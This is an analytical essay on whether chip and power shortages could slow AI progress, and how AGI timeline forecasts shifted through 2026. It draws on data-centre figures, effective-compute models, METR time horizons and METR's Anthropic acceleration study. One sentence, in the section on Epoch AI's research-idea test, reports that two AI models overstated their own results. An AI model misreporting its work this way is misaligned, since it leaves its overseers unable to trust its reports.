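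The effect of delays in opening sites depends on whether the delays stay the same or get longer. Suppose compute would otherwise grow 2.3-fold a year. If every site opens a year late, companies always have 43% of the compute they would have had, but it still grows 2.3-fold a year. If the delay gets three months longer every year, companies make nine months' progress a year, and annual growth falls to about 1.9-fold (2.3^0.75). Over four years, compute then grows 12-fold instead of 28-fold. To establish a lasting slowdown, sceptics need to show that delays will keep getting longer.

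Colossus 2 is weak evidence that electricity is holding back the richest developers. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that the site would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. By November it had an estimated 1.1 million, about a fifth less than forecast, but nothing shows that power was the reason. SpaceX's next plans are a much harder test of the claim. The company now aims to build about 13 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, with 3.6 already under construction, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. These analysts have identified more than 9 gigawatts of the capacity and think the target is possible, though they say plenty of people have told them otherwise. If SpaceX builds even half of the planned capacity by the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that electricity is the constraint for the richest developers.

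### Power for a single training run

*Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), an EPRI report produced with Epoch AI, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would each need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A run that used all of Colossus 2 today would draw about one gigawatt for its computers. From there, the power of the largest run would have to double every two years to reach 4 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or every year to reach 16.

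No single site that Epoch AI tracks is planned to be that large. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. The problem may arise well before 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million when its third building is finished. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 2.5 million would need about 2.1 gigawatts, more than any tracked site except Fairwater is expected to have.

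Splitting a training run between sites makes it easier to get enough power from the grid, because eight utilities are much more likely to find a gigawatt each within two years than one utility is to find eight. The company can also build wherever there is spare capacity. But splitting the run doesn't reduce the total power needed, and if one site loses power, the whole run may have to slow down or continue with fewer chips. Colossus 2 already has three users, so its full gigawatt may never go to a single run.

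### China's supply

China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar, which produce much less than their full capacity on average, made up 83% of it. Even at a fifth of their maximum output, they would supply about 70 gigawatts on average, more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. China has other uses for that electricity, since it accounts for almost half of the expected growth in world demand, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*.

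Plentiful power has not given China the largest data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*:

| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 1,180 | About 480 |
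| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | About $32,000 | About $79,000 |

For the same computing capacity, Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 and costs about two and a half times as much to build. Cheap electricity can offset only a little of this disadvantage. A Chinese developer that matched Colossus 2 with Huawei's chips would need about 2.3 gigawatts, which China could probably supply. But it would also need about 1.5 million chips like those at Horinger and nearly $90 billion to pay for the site.

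## How forecasts turn compute growth into dates for AGI

The delay to AGI from a shortage of chips or power would depend on how much of the shortage better software can offset. Forecasters usually combine hardware and software progress into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the computation, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

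### From growth rates to years

Suppose a developer's physical compute grows fourfold a year and better software adds a factor of three. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain takes

log(1,000) / log(12) ≈ 2.8 years

If hardware growth falls to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes 3.9 years. The slowdown delays that gain by only about 13 months because software keeps improving at its old rate.

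In 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used the 12-fold figure to calculate that by about 2028 somebody could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That jump would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The AGI dates these calculations give depend on how much effective compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says forecasters have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much would match the best AI researchers. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by 11 months. At sixfold growth, the same error moves it by 15 months, so a slowdown also makes the date less certain.

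### Why slower hardware also slows software

Software progress depends partly on hardware, because researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes chips. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, point out that the training run behind a released model follows a long period in which companies run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

Some ideas also become useful only in large models. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. According to Epoch AI, researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became crucial as models grew. A company without enough chips to train large models might never have discovered its value.

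The earlier calculation can account for this slowdown. Hardware growth falls from fourfold a year to twofold, which is one doubling a year instead of two, so its growth rate halves. If software progress depends entirely on growth in research compute, its growth rate halves too, and a threefold improvement takes two years instead of one.

| How far software growth depends on compute growth | Software gain per year | Effective compute per year | Time to 1,000-fold | Delay |
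|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Half | 2.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Entirely | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |

It is hard to know which row is closest to the truth. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. It also suspects that a few changes that work better at larger scale may explain much of the measured gain, which would favour the bottom row.

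### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Another approach extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an agent completes about half the time. METR also estimates a time horizon for 80% success.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but faster towards the end. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%.

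Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 gives these dates for tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours:

| Doubling time from February 2026 | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 8 months | August 2028 | November 2030 |

Halving the growth rate costs 15 months at 50% success and 29 months at 80%, because agents start further from the stricter target.

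Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that a compute slowdown would have just this effect. They write A for the gain from algorithms and E for the compute spent on experiments, and assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, the researchers infer that horizons rise as a fixed power of effective compute. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of horizons.

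Under OpenAI's own projections of its spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. The forecast then has agents reaching month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend alone suggests. The dates come from the slower trend up to 2025, so the length of the delays is more useful than the dates themselves.

To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. Horizons, mostly estimated from other benchmarks, rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this result decisive.

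The bigger problem is that compute and time horizons both rose smoothly for six years, so the historical record can't show how time horizons would change if compute growth slowed. The faster growth in horizons since 2024 is also hard to explain with the model, unless growth in research compute sped up by as much.

### Todd's argument that the years to 2030 are decisive

Todd argued in 2025 that companies will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow markedly. Developers have multiplied their compute so quickly partly because they could draw chips, electricity and engineers from other industries. At current rates, AI would use a huge fraction of all three by 2032, as 80,000 Hours explained in a January 2026 podcast episode. Growth would then depend on building more chip factories and making better chips. By then, training the next model could also cost $1 trillion or more,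 which investors might refuse to pay.

A slowdown would lower the chance of AGI arriving in each later year without ruling it out. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. At 12-fold annual growth, the chance of reaching AGI in a given year is about 11%. At the 3.5-fold growth in the bottom row of the first table, it is less than 6%. The podcast's host thinks AGI would still almost certainly come eventually, after "a slower grind".

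The date of the slowdown depends on money as well as factories. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. More revenue lets companies buy chips for longer, but also lets them use up the available supply sooner.

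### Whether AI researchers could escape the limit

A company that could automate its research would not need to wait for more human researchers, and might not need to wait for more chips. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then find the next improvements. The runaway version of this feedback loop is called a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues rule it out in their main model by assuming that only experiments limit research.

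They also sketch a version with research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The new term α is labour's share in research. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the chips do more research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ − β). If αλ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If αλ is smaller, progress slows until the company gets more chips. Estimates of software progress are too uncertain to show which is the case.

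Another formula gives a feel for how much chips could still matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same compute, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and raising it tenfold takes about 66 times as much. Halving the compute while keeping the same labour slows progress by 27%. AI systems doing the research also need chips to run on, which a company would have to take from its experiments or its customers.

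### Evidence from Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

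The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

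Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speed-up in progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways. The finding applies to well-specified tasks, where models have improved most.

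Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips add to the speed-up. Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out this compute for experiments. Allowing for it, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. In the formula above, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and research compute rise by the same factor. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives a similar answer, 44%.

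This is an inference about what Anthropic would want to do, so it doesn't show how much research compute the company added. But if Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow AI-assisted research much more than METR's headline figure suggests.

### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, though one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more compute and organisational investment.

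The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors. He made the comment in an interview published on 29 November.

Both statements could be true. As 80,000 Hours points out, each improvement in AI tends to be harder to find than the last, so a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep its old pace. Google DeepMind had also released more models by the time of the interview, and those may have depended more on AI than the ones in its October report. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a report with measurements.

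Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with an important research idea. In October it asked two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

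The test covers one method, and a company can benefit from models that can't invent methods unaided. Its researchers can supply the ideas while agents write the code, run the experiments and fix what breaks, so METR and Epoch AI may both be right.

In a toy example, if researchers spend a fifth of their time choosing what to try and AI does everything else instantly, each researcher gets through five times as much work. With the same compute, Greenblatt's formula then gives 2.4 times the old pace. Going much faster would require more chips or AI that can also choose what to try.

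### Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

In early 2025, reasoning models made many people expect AGI sooner. When *AI 2027* came out that April, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "strong AGI" in July 2031. A year later, their forecast had moved to November 2033.

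80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the change. People had hoped that models trained on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, would also get better at messier work, but the models still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Much of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and Ord had argued that companies could not keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. There was also little visible progress on learning from experience.

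The model behind *AI 2027* originally left out how much harder it gets to find further improvements. Correcting this pushed its forecast dates back by one to two years.

Expectations reversed again in early 2026, mainly because coding agents became much more useful. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February, and both companies said their models had helped build the new releases. 80,000 Hours warned that opinion had probably swung too far in 2025 and was probably doing so again. It also suggested that models might have become good enough for ordinary work without the underlying progress speeding up.

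The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has explained in detail why its forecast dates changed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

By April, however, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for an "Automated Coder", defined as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

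He also cut the task length he thinks an Automated Coder must handle with 80% success from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Even so, a steady trend from Opus 4.6 would not reach a working year of 2,000 hours until late 2029, so a date in mid-2028 also requires the doublings to speed up.

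By August, the group had concluded that time horizons were a weak basis for forecasting dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, though METR's surveys suggest that people estimate this speedup poorly.

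### Forecasts in late 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's report on Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. They used this figure in November. In August, even under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

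They forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's findings, the median date was February 2027. All of them now think this AI will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

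Several of these methods rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Tadepalli's lower figure for AI's share would put the speed-up due to AI at about 1.4 times instead of 1.7. It is also not reassuring that the main model assigned such a low probability to what METR found, and the group could not settle on why the model had been wrong.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years, according to the news site Nextgov/FCW. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave new odds for what he calls "Minimal AGI".

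Several prominent sceptics have also come to expect AGI sooner than they once did, though the statements cited here are older. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 article by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, in which she pointed out that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had shortened their forecasts for AI matching a human worker from decades to about ten years. LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that useful AI employees were about a decade away.

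| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date or odds | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Shane Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | November 2026 |
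| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Within two to three years | October 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns on the job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 | June 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Agents that can work as an employee or intern does | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun | AI that can replicate a human worker | About 2035 | 2025 |

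The rows list forecasts of different things. An AI that replaces AI researchers might still be a poor accountant, and an AI with the cognitive abilities of a typical person would fall well short of top experts. Patel's forecast concerns one ability that models lack. He has said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the slower rate pessimists predict.

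A compute shortage would change some of these dates much more than others. Suppose the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028, and Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress slows in proportion. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2027 would have no reason to change the date. One who expected it in 2035 because of steady compute growth would have to move it to 2042, since the last seven years of progress would take fourteen. Marcus and LeCun might not accept this calculation, because they think language models lack something that more compute will not provide.
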